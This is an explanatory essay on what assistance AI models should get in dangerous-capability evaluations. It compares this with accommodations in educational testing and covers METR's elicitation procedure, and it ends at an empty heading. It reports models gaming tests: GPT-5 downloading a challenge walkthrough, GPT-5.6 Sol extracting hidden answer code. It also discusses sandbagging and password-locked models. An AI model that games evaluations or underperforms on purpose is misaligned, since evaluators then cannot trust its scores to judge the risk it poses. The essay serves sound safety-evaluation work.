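# Deciding what assistance an AI may use during safety evaluations

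## Dangerous-capability tests and the help a model can be given

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do something that enables serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's network or coaching a novice through making a pathogen. AI companies run these tests on new models, usually before release, and also increasingly rely on outside evaluators, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the usual subjects: cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, and psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy.

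Dangerous-capability tests concern what a system can do rather than what it is inclined to do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) say that a model has a capability, roughly, if it would usually succeed when it tried, and they define its propensities as its behavioural tendencies. A model may be able to explain how to develop a bioweapon but decline every request to do so.

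Testers can seldom observe the harm itself, so Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes evaluating systems on proxy tasks, which give evidence of whether a system is near or past a capability threshold that enables severe harm. For example, testers cannot let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with an AI's help, but they can check whether the AI helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. Other proxy tasks have the model perform activities that a real attack might require, and for these testers must decide what equipment to give it.

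Companies have committed in advance to decisions based on test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls these arrangements if-then commitments. For example, if a model turns out to give novices meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction, the developer adds security measures, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. The consequences vary between companies. Under Meta's framework, the company does not release a model rated "high" and stops developing one rated "critical". Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company may release a model at the High threshold once it has sufficiently minimised the risks, while a model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development.

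In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Citing that evidence and a separate incident involving the company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and required its strictest security for work on Astra. It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

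### One task, with more and more help

Capture-the-flag challenges are a common proxy for hacking skill. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes them as gamified problems from competitions for human hackers, in which the player exploits a vulnerable system or searches files to find a secret string, the "flag". In one challenge from Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a public set of 78, the prompt states that the model has read access to a file named unpackme.flag.py, which contains a hidden flag, and gives the flag's format. Suppose that, as its name suggests, the file is a short program that contains its main code in encrypted form, along with the key, and decrypts and runs that code when started.

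A bare model can only receive and return text, so it cannot read the file despite its stated "read access". It can explain how to proceed (open the program, find the line that runs the hidden code, and make it print the code instead), but even a correct explanation earns no marks because the scorer looks for the flag. If the tester pastes the file into the prompt, the model has the key and the encrypted text, but it must then work through the decryption in writing. This is a very long calculation with many chances for error, though a computer can do it instantly.

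The next step up is a scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop, passes it tool results and manages its memory. Engineers also say "harness", and Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, treat the two words as near-synonyms. One of the eleven scaffolds they examined has only about 100 lines of code. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) documents a typical design in *ReAct Agent*. The model writes a message, the software carries out any tool call in it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model calls a special function to submit an answer. If the model stops without submitting, the software prompts it to continue. If the conversation becomes too long for the model to take in at once, the software can shorten it.

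If this loop includes one tool, a viewer for text files, the model can open unpackme.flag.py itself, read the code, and read it again after thinking. It still can't run anything, but it can build on its earlier steps, and the loop may also make it work more methodically. The scaffold for *Cybench* (2024), another collection of capture-the-flag challenges, requires the model to write a reflection, a plan, a thought and a log of past commands before each new command. The scaffold therefore also supplies a working method to a model that would not have kept such notes unprompted.

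Code execution makes the task short. The model copies the program, changes the line that runs the hidden code so that it prints the code instead, and sends a command to run the copy. An isolated environment called a container executes the command and returns the output. If the model has mistyped something, it gets an error message and corrects the mistake. Once the output shows the flag, the model submits it. The model has to find the line to change, but an encryption library does the decrypting. The container in Inspect Evals' version also includes a debugger, a program for capturing network traffic, a forensics kit and a library for writing exploits, so a tester who allows code execution there also gives the model specialist software.

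Retrieval means looking up information outside the model. A model with a fixed store of documents might look up the encryption library's manual and correct a function name it had misremembered. A model with live web access could find the same manual, but it might also find the answer posted by an earlier player, because this challenge comes from a public competition. The choice between a fixed store and the live web also affects which tasks a test can include. Inspect Evals left out 22 of the original 100 challenges because they require internet access.

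A helper model is another AI model that plans, checks or does part of the work. UK AISI's software lets a supervising agent hand a job to a specialised one, and lets a second model choose the best of several draft responses. For the file in question, a helper might catch a mistake in the altered program. It might also solve the whole challenge and return the flag, so that the model under test would only have to copy a string.

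The toolchain is all of this assistance, including minor settings, but not the model itself. For example, the InterCode test ends by default after three wrong submissions or fifty messages. When its maintainers replaced the default scaffold in April 2026, they warned that an added sentence reminding models to submit might bias them toward submitting early. An earlier Google DeepMind version of the test gave models a command shell, while the current version gives them a shell and Python. Two InterCode scores may therefore come from models given different toolchains.

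### What the score is a score of

Psychologists and educational testers use the word "construct" for the ability that a test sets out to measure, such as mathematical reasoning or skill at hacking. Testers can't observe a construct directly. They observe only a score, such as the number of flags a system found out of 78. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading that score as a measure of the ability. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it is reasonable to infer that it can handle textbook linear algebra. Inferring that it reasons like a human expert requires more evidence, because that claim goes much further beyond what was tested.

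After running the file task, a tester could claim that "this model, with this container and three attempts, can recover hidden flags". This is close to what the tester saw, and it needs enough tasks, honest scoring and a full description of the setup. The claim that "this model can recover hidden flags" drops the setup, so it needs evidence that the success did not depend on some peculiarity of the toolchain or on a component that did the hard part. A tester might run the model with other toolchains, or put a much weaker model into the same one and see whether it does just as well. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a capability claim that omits these conditions as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". That seems right, but it doesn't follow that testers should study the bare model, because people mostly use models with tools and a threshold may concern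 the combination.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026 treats tools differently in its cyber and biological tiers. "A tool-augmented model" can reach the highest cyber tier by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, so the tools are part of what is tested. The middle tier for biological and chemical weapons depends on whether the model gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021, so the test measures what the model adds to that baseline. A tester who used the same toolchain and scoring rule for both would fail to measure the intended capability in at least one of them.

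Part of the confusion comes from the word elicitation, which means getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes it as extracting latent capabilities through tool use, prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). But a better prompt draws on what the model has already learned, while an encryption library adds something it never had. Bengio and colleagues illustrate scaffolding with a calculator that improves an AI system's mathematics. A calculator would invalidate a test of multiplication, but in a test of financial planning it only removes arithmetic that the test isn't meant to measure. Educational testers call a change an accommodation if it preserves the construct (what the test is meant to measure) and a modification if it alters it.

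### Too little help and too much

Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that scores it below what it could do with help that others could obtain. Suppose a company gives its model the file task without code execution. The model describes the right method but scores zero, and the company releases it without safeguards against hacking. Anybody with a laptop can then give the model a container to run code in. The people harmed are mostly those whose systems are attacked, and they had no say in the test. Evaluators can make this error in good faith. Charnock and colleagues observe that outside evaluators often have limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time, and any of these can keep them from trying a good setup.

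Misattribution is crediting the model with performance that its toolchain supplies. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had completed a Cybench challenge by downloading a published walkthrough, searching it for text in the flag's format and submitting the correct flag it found there. This success is very weak evidence that the model can break into systems, since a real target does not come with a walkthrough. Misattribution first harms the developer, who may needlessly delay a release or add restrictions, and users, including security staff who wanted to use the model to find flaws in their own software. It is also bad for safety, because restrictions on the model will do little if the danger lies in a tool that anyone can download.

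One test can contain both errors. Open web access may inflate results on old, well-documented challenges while a tight message limit lowers them on long ones, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. A developer that tests its own model also has a stronger incentive to avoid misattribution than under-elicitation, because misattribution delays its product immediately, while the harm from under-elicitation comes later and falls largely on other people.

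### Why testers read a score as a lower bound

A genuine success on a dangerous-capability test shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do it on that attempt, with that prompt and those tools. Bengio and colleagues note that performance depends heavily on the examples and prompt used, which makes it hard to prove that a system cannot perform a dangerous task. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) accordingly models such tests as providing lower-bound estimates of what AI systems can do.

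The danger a model poses depends on the highest success rate it can reach with any toolchain that people outside the laboratory could obtain. A test measures only one toolchain or a handful. If outsiders could obtain the tested toolchain, its success rate cannot exceed that maximum and will usually fall short of it. More toolchains also become available after the test, as people build better scaffolds. That is why OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in use.

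The argument holds only under conditions that testers do not always state. If the toolchain contains something no attacker will have, such as the answer to the challenge or an unreleased helper model, it lies outside *A* and the score may be too high. Luck on a small set of tasks can also push the measured rate above the true one. Such misattribution undermines reading the score as a lower bound. Even a sound lower bound does not settle whether a low score can support a claim that a model is safe.

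Evaluators who accept all of this still hold three different views about which tools a model should have. The first is that it should have everything an attacker could obtain. OpenAI takes this view in its Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which says its tests should approximate all that the adversary in its threat model could extract "with the best presently-available scaffolds". The second is that every model should have the same tools, so that differences in scores reflect differences between models. CAISI recommends standard expectations for what agents may and may not use on each benchmark, partly to make results comparable. The third is that the tools should match the particular threat or use. One reason, given in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), is that a system assessed under restricted access may present different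 risks once it has more powerful tools, different users or another institution around it.

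## What educational testing learned about accommodations

Examiners had to decide what assistance to allow long before anyone tested a language model. A standardised test gives every test-taker the same questions, time limit and rules, so that differences in scores reflect differences between people. *Validity Issues in Accommodating NAEP Reading Tests* (Sireci, 2004) traces the idea to the earliest scientific psychologists, who kept their instruments and conditions constant for the same reason. But identical conditions can be much harder for some people than for others. A blind student who sits a printed mathematics exam will score close to zero however much mathematics she knows. Testers therefore change the conditions for some students. *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) puts the number of studies on such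 changes in the hundreds.

### Target skills and access skills

A target skill is one the tester wants to measure, and an access skill is one a person needs only in order to take the test. Lovett's *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* illustrates the difference with an exam for a class on the theory of testing. The target skills include calculating the standard error of measurement, while the access skills include reading the questions, paying attention for the whole period and filling in circles neatly with a pencil. Access skills depend on features of the exam that the examiner could change, such as the use of a pencil, which isn't needed to understand measurement error. Lovett's rule is that help should make up for missing access skills but never for missing target skills.

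When a test-taker lacks an access skill, the test contains a construct-irrelevant barrier, an obstacle that lowers the score for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. *Some Thoughts and Considerations on Accommodations in Testing*, an editorial in a psychological assessment journal, gives the example of students with muscular dystrophy. Writing long essays by hand may physically exhaust them before they have shown what they know about literature. Extra time, or permission to dictate, helps them avoid this problem while still requiring them to show their own knowledge of literature.

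Sorting skills into the two kinds is hard because it depends on how the tester has defined the construct, and testers often leave the definition vague. The chapter *Articulating Validation Arguments* gives an example from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's recurring survey of what pupils know. The plan for NAEP's reading test identifies comprehension as the construct but does not specify whether decoding, which is turning printed letters into words, is part of comprehension or a separate skill that comes before it.

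The chapter imagines Sue, a visually impaired child of about ten, who answers badly on a passage about how American colonists kept warm in winter. A tester would like to claim that Sue reads below the basic level for her grade, but her eyesight could also explain her wrong answers. Large print makes that explanation less likely and changes nothing else. Reading the passage aloud does too, but it also does the decoding for her. That does no harm if decoding is only an access skill, but if the test is meant to measure decoding, Sue's new score no longer measures what the other children's scores measure. Somebody has to decide what the test is meant to measure, and more data on Sue would not settle that.

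### Accommodation and modification

The professional reference for these decisions is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations publish jointly. Under the 2014 edition, as Rodriguez and Thurlow quote it, an accommodation should preserve the construct and produce scores comparable enough with ordinary ones for testers to pool the two. Tindal (2025), in *Rethinking “Standardization” for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access*, describes a modification as a change that leaves the construct only partly measured. Lovett accepts the distinction in theory but uses "accommodation" for both, because testers often do not know whether the scores are still comparable and can find out only from data.

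Whether a form of help counts as an accommodation depends on the skill being tested. *Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025), a review for England's exam regulator, points out that a calculator would be inappropriate in an exam on making calculations. Under the NAEP mathematics plan that the 2004 chapter examined, pupils worked without a calculator on about two-thirds of the assessment and could use one on the rest, because computation was a target skill for only some of the questions.

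Sireci argues that extra time may suit reading tests, provided that reading speed is not part of what the tester wants to measure. If the time limit is too tight for everyone, testers should lengthen it for everyone, since giving only some people more time would be unfair to the others. Sireci thinks reading a test aloud is likely to turn a test of reading comprehension into a test of listening comprehension, and recommends that testers not combine the resulting scores with standard ones. This is usually not a problem on a mathematics test, where reading is an access skill. NAEP's rules follow this reasoning. Tindal reports that they allow staff or software to read test items aloud in other subjects but not in reading.

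The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) reduces the comparison of accommodated and standard tests to two questions. The first is whether both versions measure the same construct. The second is whether, if they do, they are equally difficult and equally precise, so that a given score carries the same information in both. Extra time, for example, may make a reading test easier even though it still measures reading, and a study that Sireci cites found that giving more time was like handing out an easier version of the test. A statistician can correct for a difference in difficulty, but if the accommodation has replaced reading with listening, no such correction will turn the new score into a reading score.

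### Who should gain from the help

Experts can argue indefinitely about what a test should measure, so researchers proposed a hypothesis they could check by experiment. The interaction hypothesis holds that a valid accommodation raises the scores of students who need it and leaves other students' scores roughly unchanged. To check this, an experimenter needs average scores for students with and without a disability, with each group tested both with and without the accommodation. If both groups improve, the accommodation may be making the test easier in general, and offering it to only one group looks unfair.

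The maximum potential thesis is a reason to expect this pattern for extra time. As Zuriff (2000) describes it in *Extra examination time for students with learning disabilities*, the thesis is that students without learning disabilities already perform at their maximum under the normal time limit. Extra time therefore cannot help them, but it can help a student who reads slowly and has not reached every question.

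Differential boost is a weaker test because it allows both groups to gain, as long as the students who need the help gain more. The literature uses the two names inconsistently. Rodriguez and Thurlow swap them, and Cuff and colleagues treat them as synonyms, so it is safer to check which pattern a study found than which hypothesis it reports confirming.

### What the experiments found

The strict version has fared poorly. Zuriff examined five studies that directly tested the maximum potential thesis, several of which had flawed methods, and found only weak support for it. Sireci and two co-authors then searched the wider literature for the National Research Council's committee. They found more than 150 publications on accommodations, but only 38 analyzed the effects empirically. Of the 14 experimental papers on students with disabilities that the council lists, six found an interaction, two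 found a partial one, and six found none. The reviewers concluded that students without disabilities typically benefit too, especially from extra time, and suggested using the weaker standard of differential boost instead.

Much of the conflict seems to come from the time limits. Cuff and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of extra time, and the results varied widely. In some, everybody gained about equally. More often everybody gained but disabled students gained more, and in a few only disabled students gained. In a handful nobody gained, and in two of those most students had finished within the normal time anyway. In other studies, students without disabilities gained more, and in several of these the researchers had deliberately set limits so tight that even the extended period was too short for everyone. Another explanation is that extra time doesn't help a person who doesn't know the answer.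 In one study of the SAT, the American college admissions test, middle and high attainers gained somewhat and low attainers hardly at all.

Average effects also hide large differences between students. Cuff and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect of extra time on individual students with learning disabilities ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Cawthon, Ho and colleagues (2009), in *Multiple Constructs and Effects of Accommodations on Accommodated Test Scores*, similarly conclude from studies of extra time and reading aloud that the effect depends on the combination of student, test and help. For example, extra time helped students with disabilities more than it helped others on complex mathematics tasks that involved reading and writing, but not on bare computation problems.

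Tindal summarises a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) by Gregg and Nelson, in which extra time raised the scores of students with learning disabilities by 0.90 standard deviations and those of typical students by 0.66. That is a differential boost, but the typical students also gained a lot, even though they supposedly didn't need help. For reading aloud, a meta-analysis by Buzick and Stone found that students with disabilities gained 0.56 standard deviations on reading tests. On mathematics tests they gained 0.13 and other students 0.08, with no evidence of a differential boost. So reading aloud raised scores more on reading tests, where it is most likely to do part of the target skill for the student. A large gain would be expected whether the help removed a barrier or did the tested work for the student.

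Sireci's case on reading tests rested on a much thinner base of ten studies. Three tested some form of oral presentation alone:

- McKevitt and Elliott gave 79 eighth-graders a reading test with and without an audio recording of its content. Neither group did significantly better with the recording.
- Meloy, Deville and Frisbie tested 260 middle-school students in four subjects, including reading comprehension. Students with a reading disability gained about 0.75 standard deviations from having the test read to them and the others about 0.50, a difference that was not statistically significant.
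- Kosciolek and Ysseldyke compared 14 pupils in special education with 17 others. The first group rose from 661.4 to 691.6 and the second from 744.6 to 749.8.

The last result looks like a classic interaction, but with 31 children the larger gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Sireci counts the study as slight evidence for the hypothesis, while the National Research Council's table lists it as "no gains". There was also some contrary evidence about the construct, from an unpublished analysis. It found that answers to a reading test clustered the same way whether or not the students had heard it read aloud, which suggests the test still measured the same thing. Sireci did not think this outweighed the other evidence.

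The experiments on extra time were hardly stronger. Runyan tested 16 college students with learning disabilities and 15 without, recording their scores after the standard 20 minutes and again when they had finished. Only the students with disabilities improved significantly, but Zuriff objected that anyone who had finished within 20 minutes had no way to improve. Huesman and Frisbie found that sixth-graders with learning disabilities gained 0.61 of a school grade, while other pupils gained 0.38 in one district and 0.09 in another. Sireci reads this as a larger gain for the pupils with disabilities, yet Cuff and colleagues cite the same paper as showing gains at a similar rate. In another experiment, with 365 children, extra time did not help those with learning disabilities more than the others. Sireci's contrast between the two kinds of help therefore rests more on the argument about constructs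 than on the measured gains, which seems reasonable given how little the gains can establish.

### A worked example

Suppose students who read slowly average 40 points on a test under standard conditions and 55 with help, while other students go from 60 to 62. The gains are 15 and 2 points, so the differential boost is 13. This result also nearly satisfies the strict interaction hypothesis, because the second group barely improved. But the 13 alone doesn't show that, since other pairs of gains, such as 30 and 17, give the same difference.

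| What happens | Slow readers | Other students | Differential boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The help reaches mainly those who need it | 40 to 55 | 60 to 62 | 15 − 2 = 13 |
| The help makes the test much easier for everyone | 40 to 65 | 60 to 72 | 25 − 12 = 13 |
| The help only hinders those who don't need it | 40 to 40 | 60 to 47 | 0 − (−13) = 13 |

The result in the bottom row has occurred in practice. The National Research Council describes a study in which simplified English narrowed the gap between English learners and native speakers on a test. The gap narrowed because the native speakers did worse, while the learners did not do substantially better. Anyone who reports a boost should also report all four averages.

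A tester still has to rule out other explanations for the four averages. If the maximum score is 65, the second group had little room to rise. If the experimenter did not assign students to conditions at random, the groups may have differed from the start. If the slow readers were chosen for their unusually low scores, some of them would have done better on a second attempt without any help. A careful experiment that rules out all of these shows that this help raises the average score of slow readers on this test by more than it raises the average of the others, but it does not show that every slow reader benefits or that 55 measures their ability more accurately than 40.

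An interaction shows whom the help benefits, but not whether the help supplied an access skill or the target skill. The National Research Council illustrates this with a spelling test. Pupils write down words that they hear, and a week later they take an equivalent test on which they may ask for a dictionary. Suppose that English learners improve and native speakers do not. This result fits the interaction hypothesis perfectly, yet the second test plainly measures something other than spelling. The native speakers may have been too proud to ask for the dictionary, or may already have been near full marks.

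The council argues that finding this out requires evidence from outside the test. If accommodated and standard scores mean the same thing, they should relate in the same way to an independent measure of the ability. For admissions tests, later grades can serve as that measure. In the 1980s a four-year research programme compared test scores with subsequent grades and found that most accommodated scores were roughly comparable with standard ones. The main exception was extended time. Some students had up to 12 hours for an SAT that normally took about three, and those who reported learning disabilities earned lower college grades than their scores predicted. The gap was wider for students who had been given more time. Their high-school grades predicted their college grades well, which makes it less likely that something about college caused the gap and more likely that the generous time limits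 had inflated the scores.

Schools below college level rarely have such a measure to check test scores against. Teachers' ratings and classroom grades are unreliable, so when they correlate weakly with a test score, it is hard to tell which is inaccurate.

### Marking the scores

If nobody knows whether an accommodated score is comparable, a testing agency can attach a warning to it, called a flag. According to Sireci, the 1999 edition of the *Standards* called for no flag if credible evidence showed that scores were comparable, or if there was no reasonable basis for thinking that the accommodation affected them. If evidence was lacking, the agency was to describe the accommodation to those who use the scores, where the law permitted. The *Standards* did not specify how much evidence would count as credible, so agencies could apply the same rule and reach opposite decisions.

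Lovett notes that accommodated performance may not carry over to situations where the help is unavailable. Employers and others who use scores might therefore want a flag on those earned with accommodations. But a flag also reveals that the applicant probably has a disability, and it casts doubt on scores that may be sound. Lovett calls flagging a "problematic" solution.

Sireci proposed a way to make flags unnecessary for extra time. A random sample of ordinary test-takers would take the exam with extra time, and a comparable sample would take it with the normal time. The agency would use the difference between their scores to estimate how much easier extra time made the exam, then adjust all extended-time scores accordingly. In the worked example, this would lower the slow readers' score from 55 to about 53. The method removes only the general advantage of extra time, so it is fair if the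 remaining 13 points come from lifting a barrier. It would not fix the scores on the spelling test taken with a dictionary.

Current guidance leaves much to judgement. Lovett teaches an updated version of five questions that Phillips published in 1994. They cover whether an accommodation would change the test's statistical properties, compromise the target skills, or also benefit students without disabilities. They also cover whether the student could adapt to standard conditions instead, and whether the procedure for deciding all this is reliable. Lovett treats standard conditions as the default and asks for specific evidence of need before allowing an exception. Rodriguez and Thurlow put more weight on designing tests that need fewer exceptions, for instance by setting generous time limits when a test is not meant to measure speed. The 2014 *Standards* are still in force but under revision.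 The American Educational Research Association named the revision committee in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), and in 2026 it was still inviting comments at joint sessions with the National Council on Measurement in Education.

### How far the analogy carries to AI

The most useful lesson for AI evaluators is to define the target skill before choosing what help to allow. In the hacking challenge where a model must recover a flag from a partly encrypted program, opening the file looks like an access skill, and working out which line to change looks like a target skill. Decryption could be either, depending on whether the tester wants to measure skill at breaking into systems or at cryptography. A model that downloads a published walkthrough is like the pupil with the dictionary.

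Some of the experiments are also easier to run on models than on students. A student who has taken a test remembers it, so researchers need two matched versions and must vary which one comes first. A tester can start a model with no memory of earlier runs and give it the same tasks with and without a tool, as often as the budget allows.

Students and their families want high scores, so the rules of educational testing guard mainly against too much help. Lovett reproduces *New York Times* figures showing that 5.8% of students at the richest 1% of American schools had a formal accommodation plan of one common type, against 1.5% at the poorest 1%. Richer families may simply find it easier to get a diagnosis, but the figures are consistent with people seeking out assistance. A developer that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities has the opposite incentive, since a high score can delay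 its product. Lovett's default of requiring special evidence before adding help suits tests where the test-taker asks for more, but it transfers badly to tests where the party running them may prefer less, because it would make withholding help easy.

Fairness to the test-taker is almost irrelevant when the test-taker is an AI model. The Americans with Disabilities Act and Britain's Equality Act require testers to make reasonable adjustments because disabled people have a claim to the same opportunities as others. A model has no claim to an equal chance to show that it can write malware, so the only reason to help it is to make the conclusion more accurate. A model also has no privacy to protect, so evaluators can attach a full description of the toolchain to every score without the dispute that surrounds flagging scores from accommodated tests. Companies may still claim fair treatment, though,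 if a regulator restricts one developer's model based on a test that allowed more assistance than its competitor's did.

A harder problem is that the "disability" is often undefined for AI models. An educational tester can usually point to a diagnosis or a separate measure of reading speed, established before the test. There is no population of unimpaired models to compare with a model that can't open files, and it is unclear whether lacking a file viewer is an impairment or just part of what a language model is. If the tester infers a barrier from the failure itself, the reasoning is circular, and any failure justifies more help until the score rises. Researchers have demonstrated particular access barriers in language models and computed differential boosts for them, but they first had to decide which models counted as needing help. The SAT result is a useful warning here, because a model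 that gains nothing from a tool may have faced no barrier, or it may lack the knowledge to use what the tool provides.

Finally, evaluators use dangerous-capability scores to predict harm, so withholding help can be a mistake too. Lovett worries that people who get help in an exam won't have it at work, so their scores will overstate how well they can do the job. Attackers, however, choose their own tools. If they will have a code interpreter, a test without one predicts their success poorly, even if the interpreter does something that a tester would otherwise count as part of the target skill. An evaluator can therefore be right to allow what an educational tester would call a modification, provided that the evaluator attributes the result to the model and its tools together.

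Evaluators also have nothing like the college grades that revealed the inflated SAT scores. Those grades arrived every year for large numbers of students, and waiting for them endangered no one. An evaluator who underestimates a model's ability to help with a biological attack might not discover the error until an attack happens.

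## The case for allowing everything an attacker could obtain

Attackers choose their own tools, so some evaluators conclude that a test should allow the best tools an attacker could get. According to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, evaluation practices should uncover "the full range of what models can be used to achieve".

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, gave three reasons for this approach in its 2024 guidelines on elicitation. First, people outside the test may modify the model, for example after a company publishes its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a thief steals them. Second, even if the weights are secure, METR thought it "hard to upper-bound what might be possible with clever prompting and tooling" once many users start experimenting. Finally, a company could adjust its model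 to fail the particular tasks in a test while leaving most of the ability intact, and an evaluator who works to raise the score makes this harder to do.

New scaffolds and training methods can also make a model more capable after its pre-release test. Nobody can recall published weights, so people who have them can use every such improvement. This part of the case is weaker for closed models, because a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still restrict or withdraw the model. Researchers sometimes express improvements of this kind as a compute-equivalent gain, which *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* describes as the multiplier on training compute that would have the same effect. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation helped about as much as multiplying training compute by between five and twenty. A tester who skips elicitation may therefore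 be measuring the equivalent of a model trained with a small fraction of the compute.

The two possible errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that missing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model then makes sense whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. This is mainly an argument for acting on weak evidence, and a tester could follow it by using few tools and lowering the score that triggers an alarm. But nobody can know how much to lower that score without trying the tools.

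### METR's procedure

METR aimed only to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without making the evaluator do all of that work first. It hoped that a small, experienced team could finish within a month.

The evaluator starts with basic elicitation. This means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps, then giving it the best available scaffold. At a minimum, the model needs room to reason in writing, a command line whose output it can see, and a way to handle tasks too long for it to take in at once. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluator uses the one that scores highest. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a list of recommended practices for AI companies, adds that the tested model should be "helpful-only", meaning it does not refuse harmful requests.

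Next, the evaluator runs the model on a development set, which contains tasks reserved for practice, and reads the transcripts to find out why it failed. The evaluator fixes the most important causes and reruns the tasks, repeating this until no major type of failure remains, or until the top five causes have been addressed and new ones keep appearing. The model then attempts a separate test set, which provides the reported score.

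METR sorted the failures into three types. A spurious failure is unrelated to the model's underlying ability, and a small fix would remove it on almost any task. For example, a bug in the scaffold may cut off part of the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A tradeoff is easy to correct on one task, but the correction may make the model do worse on others. METR's example is a model that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of its budget of tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). Telling it to hurry would help on that task but lower its performance on tasks that need care.

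| Type of failure | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix it or patch over it | Fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | Make a good-faith attempt to remove it | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | Look for a fix that also suits other tasks | Leave what remains as a failure, or treat it as spurious if the evaluator chose to do so earlier |

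At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score. METR also suggested testing the procedure on a password-locked model, which is trained to perform below its ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure works well, the lock should not affect the final score.

### Spurious failures and access barriers

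Suppose a model recovers the flag from the encrypted program and prints it, but then waits for a user's permission to submit it. This failure is spurious because the model has shown the target skill and only failed to submit its answer. Fixing it by counting the run as a success is like giving marks to a student who wrote the right answer in the wrong box.

METR sorts failures by how easy they are to fix, while educational testers sort skills by whether the test is meant to measure them, so the two methods can disagree. For example, METR counts a failure as spurious if the model lacked a few generally useful facts that a short text added to every prompt would supply. An educational tester would first ask whether the test was meant to measure knowledge of those facts. METR's rule makes sense for a test of danger because an attacker can paste in the same text, whatever skill it replaces.

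Inferring a barrier from the failure itself is circular, so METR proposed some checks. If a failure comes from the model's habits rather than its ability, an attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot it, and it should recur, mostly in the same direction. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a bad habit that training could correct, but one that errs in both directions probably has poor judgement, which is a real failure. METR also wanted a written explanation for every run scored as a failure, so that an outsider could check the classification.

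METR's rules deliberately make it harder to lower a model's score than to raise it. Evaluators should not use their discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat in a way that lowers the total score. If they suspect a success was undeserved, METR recommends altering and rerunning the task only when there is a clear bug, or when a new human attempt shows that the task has become significantly easier. Otherwise, a developer could get a reassuring result by dismissing its model's successes as flukes.

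### What METR has done since

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it had not confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure are natural groups.

In a companion experiment on how much elicitation adds, METR (2024) ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks that it had not used to develop its scaffolds. In the same simple scaffold, the raw model succeeded on 5% of tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 release on 30%. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. This raised the rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from OpenAI's own training after the initial stage. Two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

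The experiment supports METR's insistence on basic elicitation and shows that a poorly chosen scaffold can lower a score. It is weaker evidence that further elicitation would have added little, because METR had limited fine-tuning access and tried a narrow set of techniques. METR itself expected "substantial headroom".

By 2026, METR's main difficulty was interpreting models' successes. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model and a guide to setting up its own scaffold, the kind of help the 2024 guidelines call for. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its simple scaffold. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

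The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs. Counting them as failures gave about 11 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. The 2024 procedure guards mainly against scores that are too low, but here the treatment of successes changed the result more than twentyfold. METR also thought the scaffold's prompts and task wording could influence how often a model cheats, so assistance can affect this part of a score too.

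METR still evaluates new models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. But its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* emphasizes evidence from inside AI companies, such as incident records and whether a company's own agents could do serious harm without being caught.

### An attacker with a small budget

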